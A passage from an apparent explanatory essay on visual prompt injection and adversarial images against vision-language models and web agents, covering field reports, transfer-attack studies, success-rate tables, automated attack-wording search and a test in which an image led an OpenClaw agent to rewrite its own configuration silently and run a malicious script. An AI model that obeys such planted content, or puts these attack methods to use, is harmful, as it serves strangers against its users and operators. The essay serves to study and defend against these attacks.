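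The instructions were deliberately harmless, such as telling the model to call an office a library, and no robot or person acted on the answer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) comes closer to a dangerous situation. Its 600 test images for wearable devices include 100 of exit signs and 100 of stairs. Vulnerability varied substantially between models and situations, and stronger reasoning did not necessarily help. A wrong answer about stairs could injure a blind user, but that injury is still an inference.

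### What has happened outside laboratories

Criminals have started to target AI agents, so far mainly with text. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two live campaigns. The first used a fake documentation site for a programming library. Instructions outside the visible page and in its metadata directed agents to pay for a $3 licence key. The second used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site.

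Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid the fraudster: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, though a sensible operator would set one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine when they lacked the real address, but none did when they had it for comparison. The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler did not identify any real user whose agent had paid.

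*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the closest case to a hostile image. A scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the page. One used code to draw hidden text on a canvas, an area of pixels on a web page, where software that reads words in pictures might find it. This arguably counts as a hostile image, since it was meant to steer a model against the company using that model. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad checker.

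In one larger search, Google looked through an archive of public web pages for wording typical of instructions to AI systems. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and requests that AI systems stay away. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but few were sophisticated. In another large search, Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 archived pages, or about eight pages in every million. Cases from two other sources brought their total to about 15,400, of which roughly 4,100 were meant to protect data, 3,100 to expose bots and only 13 to steal information.

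Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on such pages. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and at most 1.1% when they also received the page's structure. None of these four field reports documents a successful crime that used a hostile image.

### Is the threat small, or hard to detect?

One explanation is that criminals have little reason to use images. Hidden text takes little effort and requires no mathematics, and someone who controls a web page can usually add text as easily as a picture. The fake documentation site also showed its payment demand to human visitors, so the fraudster didn't depend on agents. If even simple text attacks are rare and mostly crude, computed images are probably rarer still.

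But the searches could hardly have found hostile images. Google and Khodayari and colleagues began by searching the text of web pages for known phrases, a method that can't detect words inside an image, let alone a perturbation. Google's archive also left out most social media, and neither search covered private chats, e-mails or hospital files. Victims may not notice an attack, because a user who receives a wrong answer will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake. The cancer study shows how common such mistakes can be.

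How much the lack of reports should count depends on whether an attack would have come to light. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that attacks are common, given no reports = prior odds × P(no reports | common) / P(no reports | rare)

The lack of public reports is fair evidence against widespread theft through hostile images, but very weak evidence against subtle manipulation of answers. Stolen money leaves records and complaints, while a slanted answer may leave nothing. As an illustration, suppose that each kind of attack is equally likely to be common or rare, and that rare attacks would produce no reports. If common theft had an 80% chance of leading to a public report, the lack of one reduces the odds that theft is common from 1 to 0.2. If common slanting of answers had only a 10% chance of leading to a report, the odds that it is common fall only to 0.9.

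Criminals may not keep preferring text to images. According to IT-Online, DeepKeep found that models which refused an instruction in text could follow it in an image. If this holds widely, better defences against text would make images more attractive to attackers. An agent that works only from screenshots also never receives off-screen text or metadata, so an attacker would have to put the message in the screenshot's pixels. Researchers could test for a shift to images by having vision-language models read the pictures in a web archive and then checking for instructions that people can't easily see. This would reveal written instructions, but adversarial perturbations would need a different search.

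## Do the attacks work on models whose weights are secret?

Schlarmann and Hein could read every weight of the model they attacked, but companies keep the weights of many popular vision-language models secret. A third party who wants to steer one of these models can compute an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, or send images to the secret model and learn from its answers. Transferred images have mostly failed when researchers needed exact output, such as a working command. Learning from the secret model's answers has succeeded against leading commercial models, but mostly with images containing writing that a person could read.

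### Why a perturbation may fail on another model

The linear model from the first section shows what can go wrong. There, the sign of each weight told the attacker which way to change the pixel value, so on a second model a change helps only where that model's weight has the same sign. If the signs agree for a share q of the values, and all weights have the same size, then

shift on the second model = (2q − 1) × shift on the first model.

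In the earlier example, the perturbation shifted the first model's score by 5.9, enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. If the signs agree for 60% of the values, the second model's score shifts by about 1.2, which raises a probability of 5% to only 15%. If they agree for half of the values, the perturbation has no more effect than random noise.

Altered images often transfer between image classifiers, so these models evidently have a lot in common. But a vision-language model also has a projection, which developers usually train separately for each model, so the same picture reaches each language model in a different form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) likens an image to a direct change in a model's internal activations, and describes text as data that all models share. In its tests on 16 open models, text jailbreaks could transfer, apparently best between models from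 the same language-model family. Image jailbreaks had not transferred among models of this type.

The attacker's goal matters too. To make a classifier mislabel a photo, an attacker only has to push one score past another. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with K labels has K possible outputs, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible answers of length L. That count can't be the whole explanation, because white-box attackers force exact sentences without much trouble. The probabilities make the difficulty clearer:

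P(success) = sum of p(y | x̃) over every answer y that the attacker would accept

If the attacker only wants a wrong description, any of thousands of sentences will do, and the chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. But if the attacker wants a particular tool call (a command in a fixed format that software then carries out), only one output will work. Every token must be right, as with the longer sentence in the 2023 experiment, so even a modest loss of precision in transfer can make the command fail.

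### Failed attempts at transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They studied jailbreaks, but a third party who lacks a model's weights also needs images that transfer from one model to another. Every image worked on the model it was optimised against, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

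Schaeffer and colleagues got some transfer only between near-copies. In one test, four models started from the same encoder, language model and projection, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image computed for one of them raised the others' score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together worked almost as well as attacking the target itself. This group attack failed only on a relative whose developers had first trained the projection on its own. The researchers therefore suspect that transfer depends heavily on how image vectors enter the language model.

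Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a more general conjecture, that image attacks transfer poorly because attackers have so many possible images to choose from. A 512×512-pixel image can take roughly 10^1,900,000 forms, while a typical 20-token text attack can take around 10^100. An attacker can therefore quickly find an image that works on the models at hand, and that image need not exploit a weakness that other models share. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one. It would also mean that attackers might get better transfer by restricting what they change. The researchers claim only that they failed to find transferable attacks, not that none exist.

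Two years later, Chen and colleagues tested gradient-based transfer attacks with goals a third party might have. The attacker wanted the model either to reveal a private detail from the operator's instructions or to make a tool call with exact arguments. They tested three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three open ones. One attack, from Wu, Shah and colleagues' *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), optimises the image against four versions of CLIP. Chen and colleagues built another, which used three small open vision-language models. Neither attack limited the pixel changes, and both scored 0% on every model for both goals. A third attack, CoTTA, reached 10% for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never more than 1% for private details.

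These zeros are strong evidence that the attacks of 2026 don't work on models with secret weights, since the researchers gave the attacker more freedom than a real third party would usually have. They are weaker evidence that a larger effort would fail, because the open models behind the home-made attack had only three to four billion parameters and commercial models may have little in common with them.

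### Looser goals transfer better

An attacker who only wants a wrong description does much better. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe a photo as an entirely different picture. They altered each photo so that its vector in three open CLIP models moved towards the vector of a false caption. They started with the parts of the photo that an open vision-language model attended to most.

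With a perturbation budget of 16/255, attacks made without access to the models' weights produced the false description in 35% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, 42% on GPT-5 mini, 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 59% on Grok 4 Fast and 68% on GPT-4.1. A plausible reason they transfer is that closed models also organise images partly by meaning, so a change that moves an image towards "a dog on a beach" in one encoder often moves it in a similar direction in another. The target model then describes the false content in its own words.

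That freedom also explains why the percentages are so high. Kwak and colleagues counted an attack as successful if another AI model rated the similarity between the description and the false caption above 0.5. A description that mentions the right animal in the wrong place might pass. The same perturbation would probably be no good for phishing, because a web address with one wrong letter would be useless. Still, a false description could mislead a blind user or a shopping assistant. This kind of transfer has also improved quickly, since two earlier methods succeeded only 0% to 7% of the time on the same five models.

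Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, tested an attack that alters only the image. In 66% of cases in a black-box setting, it got models to carry out a different task from the one the user had typed. They optimised the image against the middle layers of open models, where they found that the models combine the picture and the question. Their attacker knows the user's exact question and has the original image, which is more than most third parties would have. A black-box target can also be an open model, so the 66% doesn't necessarily conflict with the zeros on commercial models.

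### Altered pictures on web pages

Attacks on agents can do more harm because an agent can act on a wrong choice, for example by buying something. Wu and colleagues built VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker is a seller or poster who can change each pixel value in one picture by at most 16/256. The picture takes up less than 5% of the page. In the best-known result, an agent running on GPT-4V, a closed model, did what the attacker wanted in 67% of the tasks.

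That figure is not evidence of transfer, however, because the attack targeted a small open model that captioned each picture for GPT-4V. The attacker had the captioner's weights and used them to make it write the attacker's message. The same attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 31% of the tasks. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, so that the attacker had no weights to use, the rate dropped to 19%, and without captions it was 10%. An operator who combines a closed model with open components can therefore expose it to white-box attacks.

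Wu and colleagues also tested why so few attacks worked in the fully closed setting. In a simplified version with one picture on a blank page, 29% to 55% of attacks succeeded, with higher rates when the picture took up more of the page. Adding text that described the original picture lowered every rate, to between 13% and 38%. Web pages usually have such text next to a product photo, but a phone app may show a large picture with very few words.

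Later attacks on web agents are far more successful, but they again need the weights. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker an area of about 300×300 pixels, such as an advertising slot. They used an image generator to redraw the advert slightly, then made small changes to its darkest pixels. Four open models running SeeAct, a standard web agent, proposed the attacker's action 95% to 98% of the time. The agent then picked both the action and the page element the attacker wanted in 70% to 97% of cases. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that needing gradients limits the attack against closed models.

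Many agents label the items on a page, and the model answers with the label of the item to click. If the page loads in a different order, the attacker's product gets a different label, and an image that forces "click item 7" sends the agent to someone else's product. Earlier attacks had overlooked this problem. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed it by optimising each image over many rearranged pages, using the label that the attacker's product had on each page. They also traced which parts of the model's answer the agent's software acts on, and optimised the images to produce only those tokens.

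The WebMirage attack made agents click the attacker's item 91.9% of the time, averaged over four agent set-ups, even though the attacker did not know the user's exact request. Limiting the target to the tokens that mattered cut its average length from 88 to 9.5 tokens and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%, which fits the idea that short targets are easier to force.

WebMirage also has one of the clearest tests of transfer. Images computed on one model still worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, such as a newer version or a model built from similar parts. Between different model families, the rate was 4.5% to 24%. The perturbation still always made the attacker's command more likely, but usually not by enough to change what the agent did, as in the linear example with 60% agreement.

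The high rates between related models seem inconsistent with the partial transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found between near-copies. The attacks' different goals may explain this, since an agent needs only a few tokens to click on an item, while a jailbroken model has to write a whole harmful answer. Secret weights offer little protection if an attacker can download a close relative of the model, which may be true for a company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private.

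### Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success

| Study | What the attacker could read | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and colleagues | Other models only | A description similar enough to a false caption | 35–68% on closed models |
| Wu and colleagues | The open captioner | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | 31% on GPT-4o, 67% on GPT-4V |
| Wu and colleagues | Other models only | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | 10–19% on GPT-4o |
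| Chen and colleagues, gradient attacks | Other models only | The exact tool call, or the private detail in the answer | 0–10% |
| Dai and colleagues | The target model | SeeAct picks the exact action and page element | 70–97% |
| Han and colleagues | The target model | The browser clicks the attacker's item | 85–96% |
| Han and colleagues | A close relative of the target | The browser clicks the attacker's item | 81–94% |
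| Han and colleagues | A model from another family | The browser clicks the attacker's item | 4.5–24% |

Attackers without access to the target model or a related one did well only when a roughly similar description counted as success. Kwak and colleagues reported progress on transfer in the same year that Chen and colleagues found almost none, but the two findings could both be correct.

The definition of success can matter even when the attacker has full access. When Han and colleagues adapted the attack from VisualWebArena-Adv to their own agents and counted only clicks that the browser carried out, it succeeded 9% to 16% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the adaptation, because on two of the agents they had to aim the attack at the model's written reasoning instead of a caption. But an attack can change what a model writes about a page without changing what the agent does next.

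Wu and colleagues' attack on CLIP achieved its goal in 10% of tasks against GPT-4o. Two years later, Chen and colleagues never succeeded with it, even with unlimited pixel changes. They set stricter goals but also tested newer models, and the two studies don't show which difference mattered more.

### Readable text, refined by trial and error

Chen and colleagues had more success when they stopped using gradients and wrote text on the image. Writing the attacker's instruction there, as earlier researchers had done, produced the desired tool call at most 18% of the time on the commercial models. In their own method, Repeat-After-Me, the attacker instead writes the opening of the desired reply and asks the model to start with it. The model can do this and still answer the user's question, so the two requests compete less. This change alone raised the average success rate for tool calls across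 all six models from 8.7% to 31.7%.

They then automated the search for better wording. In each round, one AI model proposed 32 versions, the target model responded to each, and a judge scored the responses from 1 to 10. The best version became the starting point for the next round. The search drew on a library of wordings that had worked before and could run for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries to the target. Successful searches took a median of one round on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Claude Opus 4.7. For the last two models, that is roughly 400 and 500 queries, which a criminal with a valuable target could afford, but which would be expensive for one who needs a new image for every victim.

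The table gives the results on the commercial models. Each test used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question about its contents.

| Model | Reveals private detail | Makes exact tool call | Tool call, wording moved to another image and question | Tool call, writing almost blended into the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 30% | 0% |
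| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 56% | 77% |

The operator's instructions told the models not to reveal the private details and to use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The results are therefore much better evidence for the gap premise than the 2023 experiments, whose target models had weak safety training or none.

However, for the 90% to 99% figures on private details, Chen and colleagues counted a success when the detail appeared in the model's answer. In a private chat, only the user would see that answer, and the detail may well be their own. The leak becomes useful to a third party when the answer goes to a shared channel, or when the model also has a tool that can send it elsewhere. The 47% and 85% figures for tool calls are more worrying because a tool call is more directly dangerous.

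In the main test, the search used the same image and question as the final attack. A real attacker often can't know what the user will ask. When the researchers moved the finished wording to another image with another question, the attack kept about two thirds of its success rate. Of the images tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, 20% also worked on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those rates are less than half of what tuning directly on the target model achieved, but far higher than those of any gradient-based attack. Readable text probably transfers better because every model reads the same words.

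Chen and colleagues' set-up may overstate the danger to agents because it placed the image in the user's message, as happens when someone uploads a receipt. An agent that fetches a web page may instead receive the image as tool output, which developers train models to trust less. The researchers expect their attack to be weaker in that case but did not test it.

### A test on a working agent

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can join conversations on the chat service Discord. The attacker was another member of the Discord channel. OpenClaw marks messages from other members as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in them.

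The researchers first simulated the assistant. The attacker tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files, which it loads as trusted instructions each time it starts. If the attack succeeded, the assistant would keep following the attacker's instructions after a restart. For an attack to count, the assistant also had to stay silent in the channel, since an odd reply might alert the owner. Despite a long search, attacks with text alone never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker sent a message and an image together, the rates rose to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

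The researchers then sent one of these images and a message to a real OpenClaw agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its configuration, and after a follow-up message it downloaded and ran a malicious script. This single run shows that the whole attack can work outside a simulation, but not how often. The attacker's text contributed to the result, although the comparison with text alone suggests that the image was decisive.

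The developers of all three commercial models have since released newer ones, so these percentages are a better guide to the state of defences in 2026 than to how any current product would respond. Refining visible content through repeated queries still seems effective. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used this approach on pop-ups with harmless-looking requests, such as signing in again. Although the attacker had only ten rounds of feedback, agents with various added defences completed the harmful action about 92% of the time. On fake sign-in pages, typing anything into the form counted as completing the action, even if the agent didn't enter a real password.

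### How much control is left, and how visible it is

A third party can control an open model by slightly altering the pixels of a picture, making the model produce the exact sentence or click they want. This also works on some systems with secret weights that rely on an open captioner or were built from a model that anyone can download.

For closed models without such a relative, a third party can fairly often change what the model reports seeing, with pixel changes that are small but not tiny. To make the model issue an exact command, the third party has to put text in the image, and on two of the three commercial models that text had to be easy to see. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made the tool call 47% of the time when the text stood out clearly and never when it almost blended into the page. Very small lettering also reduced their rates, to 7% and 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still made the call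 77% of the time with the faintest text, so a nearly invisible attack can work on some closed models.

DeepKeep's nearly invisible writing worked on earlier Claude and GPT models, which seems to conflict with the two 0% results. DeepKeep didn't report success rates, so a few successes among many attempts could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues also seem to have tuned their text at full contrast and then faded it, so an attacker who tuned faint text from the start might do better than 0%.

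What counts as "imperceptible" varies between papers. Schlarmann and Hein used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, but most of the later attacks on web agents use 16/255. When Han and colleagues halved that budget, WebMirage's success rate on shopping sites fell from 94% to 73%. To test how suspicious their MIRAGE adverts looked, Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of screenshots and asked them to pick the one that looked malicious. The participants picked the MIRAGE version in 22 of 300 comparisons. The alternative in each pair was another attack, often with visible text, so the result shows that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than those attacks, but not that anyone would overlook it on a normal page.

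Someone who uploads a photo to a chatbot would probably notice a strange line of text across the top, so a closed model is considerably safer for that user than the 2023 experiment suggested. But when an agent processes images that nobody checks first, an attacker can use plainly visible text.

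## Is resisting hostile images part of alignment?

In Chen and colleagues' tests, images often got leading commercial models to use a tool against the operator's instructions. Whether this counts as a failure of alignment depends on what "alignment" means. The definition also affects the gap premise, the claim that existing alignment training doesn't stop hostile images. The premise is true but unsurprising if alignment only means refusing to produce harmful text, because the training wasn't meant to stop such images. But if alignment means serving the right people, the training failed to do what it was meant to do.

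### Alignment, robustness and security

Carlini and colleagues describe aligned models as tuned to the goals of their creators, which in 2023 meant being "helpful and harmless". Their experiments tested only for harmlessness, counting an output as harmful if it contained a word from a list of toxic words. "Please reset your password" would count as aligned under this test.

OpenAI now uses "alignment" more broadly. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the revision as alignment work and named faithfulness to human intent as its foundation. In this sense, an aligned model follows the intent of the people entitled to direct it.

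Robustness means that a model's answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, for instance when a photo is slightly darker. These changes don't have to come from an attacker. Security means that a system keeps working as intended when someone is trying to make it fail.

A model can handle ordinary variation well and still be insecure. Suppose it fails on one in a million ordinary photos. A test with 10,000 photos would find no failure 99% of the time, and most users would never see one. But an attacker can search for an image that makes the model fail.

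Carlini and colleagues wanted to bring the fields together. They used the term "adversarial alignment" for the question of whether a model stays aligned when someone builds inputs to break it. They gave two reasons for studying such inputs. Real attackers may use them, and the worst case can be worth knowing even if nobody would cause it deliberately, as with a self-driving car.

They also showed how hard it is to establish that a model is safe in the worst case. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, a small older language model, produce a very unlikely token. They then tested whether two existing attacks could find texts that did the same. Every case had a solution, but the better attack found one in 11.1% of cases, and in only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. A model that withstands the known attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one.

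### Three views of the problem

One view, which might be called the intent view, is that obeying a stranger's image is plainly a failure of alignment. OpenAI (2025) took this view in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, where it listed under "misaligned goals" a model being misled by a third party, for example by malicious instructions hidden in a website. The 2026 edition puts the rules about whose instructions count in its section on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

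The best argument for the intent view is that nobody can serve a person's wishes without telling them apart from other people's. Few employers would call a secretary loyal if she ran every errand that passers-by wrote on her notepad, even when each errand was harmless.

In the security view, hostile images belong to a separate discipline with its own methods. Chen and colleagues present visual prompt injection this way. They cite OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software risks, which ranks prompt injection as the top security risk for AI agents. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call it a core security principle that any third-party content may be adversarial and so cannot be trusted.

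This principle applies even to a well-intentioned model, because it can still be fooled. Security engineers therefore plan for the model to fail. They write down what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and they limit the damage a fooled model could do. A company that treats the problem as one of alignment may respond with more training, when removing the agent's access to a bank account would protect the money whether or not the training works.

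The security view has a weakness too. The model is often the only component that processes the image together with the user's request, so it may be the only one able to detect a conflict between them. Limits on access also can't protect a user who only wants an accurate description of the image. Some of the protection therefore has to come from the model's behaviour, which developers shape through training.

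OpenAI has since moved some way towards the security view. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two editions of the spec and found that third-party manipulation is now a separate category of risk, alongside failures that originate with the model and harmful instructions from users or operators. Thezvi saw the point of treating third parties separately, but wanted to keep the old distinction between misaligned goals and mistakes in carrying out a task.

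On the accountability view, who has to prevent the harm matters more than whether it is called an alignment failure, because a user who loses money to a phishing link loses the same amount either way. Schlarmann and Hein's conclusion fits this view, since they call for countermeasures in every deployed model without saying which discipline should supply them.

The 2025 Model Spec also divides the work of resisting hostile content between the model and the operator. It tells the model to distrust outside content, but strongly advises operators to put such content in marked blocks, and warns that without them the model may have extreme difficulty telling hostile instructions from the operator's own. If an operator skips this step and an attack succeeds, calling the result misalignment puts all the blame on the model's developer.

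Still, the label can affect which team gets the budget, which tests a company runs before release, and what customers expect when the company calls a model aligned. If the company means only that the model refuses to help build weapons, a customer who connects it to an inbox could easily make the mistake of assuming that it also resists hostile images in emails.

### Why refusal training misses the problem

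Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests and harmful content. A third party often wants output that is harmless in itself.

A model should e-mail a spreadsheet to someone called Anna if the user asked for it, but not if the instruction came from writing in an image. The tool call can be identical in both cases, so checking whether it is right requires knowing where the request came from.

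Advertisements and links raise the same difficulty, because some users ask for them. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a website instructs visiting language models to end their answers with a "Read more" link. The model should leave the link out, even if the address looks innocent, because the website has no authority to give that instruction. A false caption poses a different problem, because its wording doesn't reveal the error. To catch "a dog on a beach" as a caption for a photo of a stop sign, the check would need an independent and correct reading of the picture.

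The alignment training of 2023 also seems to have made it hardly any harder to use an image to force a model to produce the toxic text that the training was meant to prevent. Carlini and colleagues measured how much each successful attack changed the image, using the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For MiniGPT-4, the average was 2.51 without reinforcement learning from human feedback and 2.71 with it, a small difference compared with the variation between images. For LLaVA it was only 0.86, although both models were built on Vicuna, so how the developers connected images to the language model may have mattered more than the extra alignment training. The measure is rough because each attack stopped once it succeeded, so a smaller change might also have worked.

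### What developers' rules say about images

Developers have written rules that address the problem more directly than refusal training does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions come from different sources and can conflict, so each one gets a level of authority. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. In the 2025 edition, it runs from highest to lowest as follows:

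1. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
3. Instructions from the operator, whom OpenAI calls the developer.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override.
6. Content with no authority, which includes images, file attachments, tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

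The model first collects the instructions that might apply, from the Model Spec and from the plain text of messages by OpenAI, the operator and the user. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one or that a later message of the same rank has replaced. By default, the model does not collect instructions from images. It should treat them as information, so it may report that a sign reads "Send me the file", but it should not send the file.

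Giving the model's own messages the lowest priority also addresses dialog poisoning, a 2023 attack in which a model obeyed an instruction that the attacker had forced it to write.

Under the first Model Spec, from 2024, models were already supposed to treat instructions in images and files as information. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* called the rule "very good". According to thezvi, the 2026 edition leaves the ranking basically unchanged.

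In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly told Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information rather than as commands. The two companies' documents differ more in their general approach. According to thezvi, OpenAI's consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue.

The gap has therefore changed since 2023. Two leading developers have for some time had a suitable rule for instructions written in images, but their models do not always follow it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

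Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have to make difficult judgements, because users often want it to follow instructions in outside content. A user might upload a photo of a handwritten to-do list and ask the model to work through it. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the notes in the project's files. For tool results, the 2025 Model Spec advises the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask first.

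One of OpenAI's examples shows why a ranking isn't enough. A user tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has changed the page to include instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user has given the wiki authority, so rank alone would let these instructions through. The model should notice that no IT department would normally ask for this, and check with the user before acting. That takes some knowledge of how companies work, and the attacker can respond by asking for something less obviously wrong.

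### Four cases

The three views are easier to compare on particular cases. In each case below, an honest user gets a bad result from an image.

| Case | Is there an attacker? | What goes wrong | Can ranked authority help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo with a written command | Yes | The model obeys the wrong person | Yes |
| A stop sign that an invisible change makes the model read as a speed limit | Yes | The model misperceives the picture | No, because there is no instruction |
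| A false but convincing pop-up | Yes | The model believes a lie | Partly |
| A badly blurred photo | No | The picture contains too little information | No |

The written command fits the intent view best, because the model reads the words correctly and then does what a stranger wants. A defender of the security view could reply that the model may have the right priorities and only misidentify the source, like an employee who acts on a forged memo. One could test this by telling the model that a stranger wrote the text. Its priorities would be at fault if it still obeyed, while stopping would suggest that it had misidentified the source. The experiments on role confusion suggest the second explanation, at least for text, because forged reasoning worked mainly when it sounded like the model's own.

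The model also shouldn't ignore all writing in pictures. If a blind user asks how to leave a building and the photo shows a door marked "Alarmed, use other exit", the model should tell the user what the sign says and probably recommend the other exit. The model doesn't have to obey the sign, but the sign is good evidence about the door, and the user wants to get out without setting off an alarm.

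With the stop sign, the model obeys no one. It may be trying as hard as it can to help the driver, and it gives the wrong answer because it has misread the picture. Zhang and colleagues study this kind of attack. They call an image an illusion if it looks unchanged to a person but the encoder gives it a vector close to that of something else the attacker has chosen. The attacker solves

minimise over δ:  1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y))

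where x is the original image, δ the perturbation, y the attacker's text (such as "speed limit sign") and θ the encoder, which turns each of them into a vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the attacker is trying to bring the expression down to zero. Zhang and colleagues call this closeness "alignment" too, which has nothing to do with anyone's intentions.

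Their attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in classification tasks when they had access to the weights of two open encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. They also fooled Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder with secret weights, on 42% of the examples by combining images computed on open encoders with repeated queries. The altered images could be closer to the false text than genuine images were to their true descriptions, so a system that compares vectors can score the altered image as the better match.

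It is clearer to call the stop sign case a failure of robustness that an attacker has exploited, which also makes it a security problem. A supporter of the intent view might call it misalignment, since the driver didn't intend to run a stop sign. But then every wrong translation and arithmetic error would also be misalignment, and the word would no longer distinguish a disloyal model from an inaccurate one. The intent view is still relevant to how much a model should rely on one picture when a mistake could kill someone.

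An attacker can also use the same mathematics to make a model issue a tool call, and then it is less clear what has failed than when the model misperceives an image. The attacker has made certain output tokens more probable, but the picture contains no readable instruction for the model to rank, and the model need not have mistaken one object for another. A rule about instructions is therefore not a reliable defence, because the model may never treat the perturbation as an instruction.

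The pop-up is closer to ordinary fraud. Suppose a thief puts a window on a web page with a false message that the session has expired and a form for the user to sign in again. The agent reads the message correctly, and a user who has asked it to finish a purchase would normally want it to deal with such windows. Ranking sources by authority helps when a pop-up contains an instruction to abandon the task, but much less when it contains a false claim about what the task requires.

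OpenAI's rules deal with this partly by requiring caution about consequences. In one example from 2025, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page offers an instant check through a URL that would include their social security number. The model should look for an official source instead. Clubic's *ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes an example from the new edition, in which the user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices of up to $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. Nobody has given the model an improper order in either case, but a person looking after the user's interests would hesitate.

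How much the model is to blame depends on how convincing the deception is. An agent shows poor judgement if it falls for a pop-up that most people would ignore, as agents did in the 2024 experiments. If the pop-up would have fooled a careful person, better alignment may not help, and the user's protection depends on what the agent can do without approval. The 2026 Model Spec arguably makes one safeguard easier to remove, because users can now override the rule about limiting side effects, which was previously a root rule. A hostile image should not be able to override the rule, because it has less authority than the user.

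Suppose a blind user photographs a medicine label, the camera shakes, and the model reads out the wrong dose. No third party is involved, so the case falls outside Schlarmann and Hein's argument. The 2025 Model Spec classes a wrong dose as an error of execution and lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies. Even people can find it difficult to recognise when to express uncertainty. In the VizWiz photos, which were taken by blind people, Schlarmann and Hein noticed that the human answers to a question often included both "unanswerable" and accurate descriptions of the image.

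This case is the strongest support for the accountability view. The wrong dose is as dangerous as it would be if someone had tampered with the photo, and no attacker shares the blame with the companies that built and sold the product. But the remedies for accidents and attacks differ. A model that flags labels it can't read would protect the user from a shaky camera. This might do nothing against a computed perturbation, because the model can misread the altered label with high confidence.

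## Can training make a model resist altered images?

The remedy premise holds only if countermeasures work and their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. The main candidate against invisible changes to an image is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images altered to maximize its error. This can stop a third party from using very small pixel changes to make the model output a chosen sentence. But the model still makes far more mistakes on altered images than on ordinary ones, and it usually does somewhat worse on ordinary images than it did before.

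### An attack before every update

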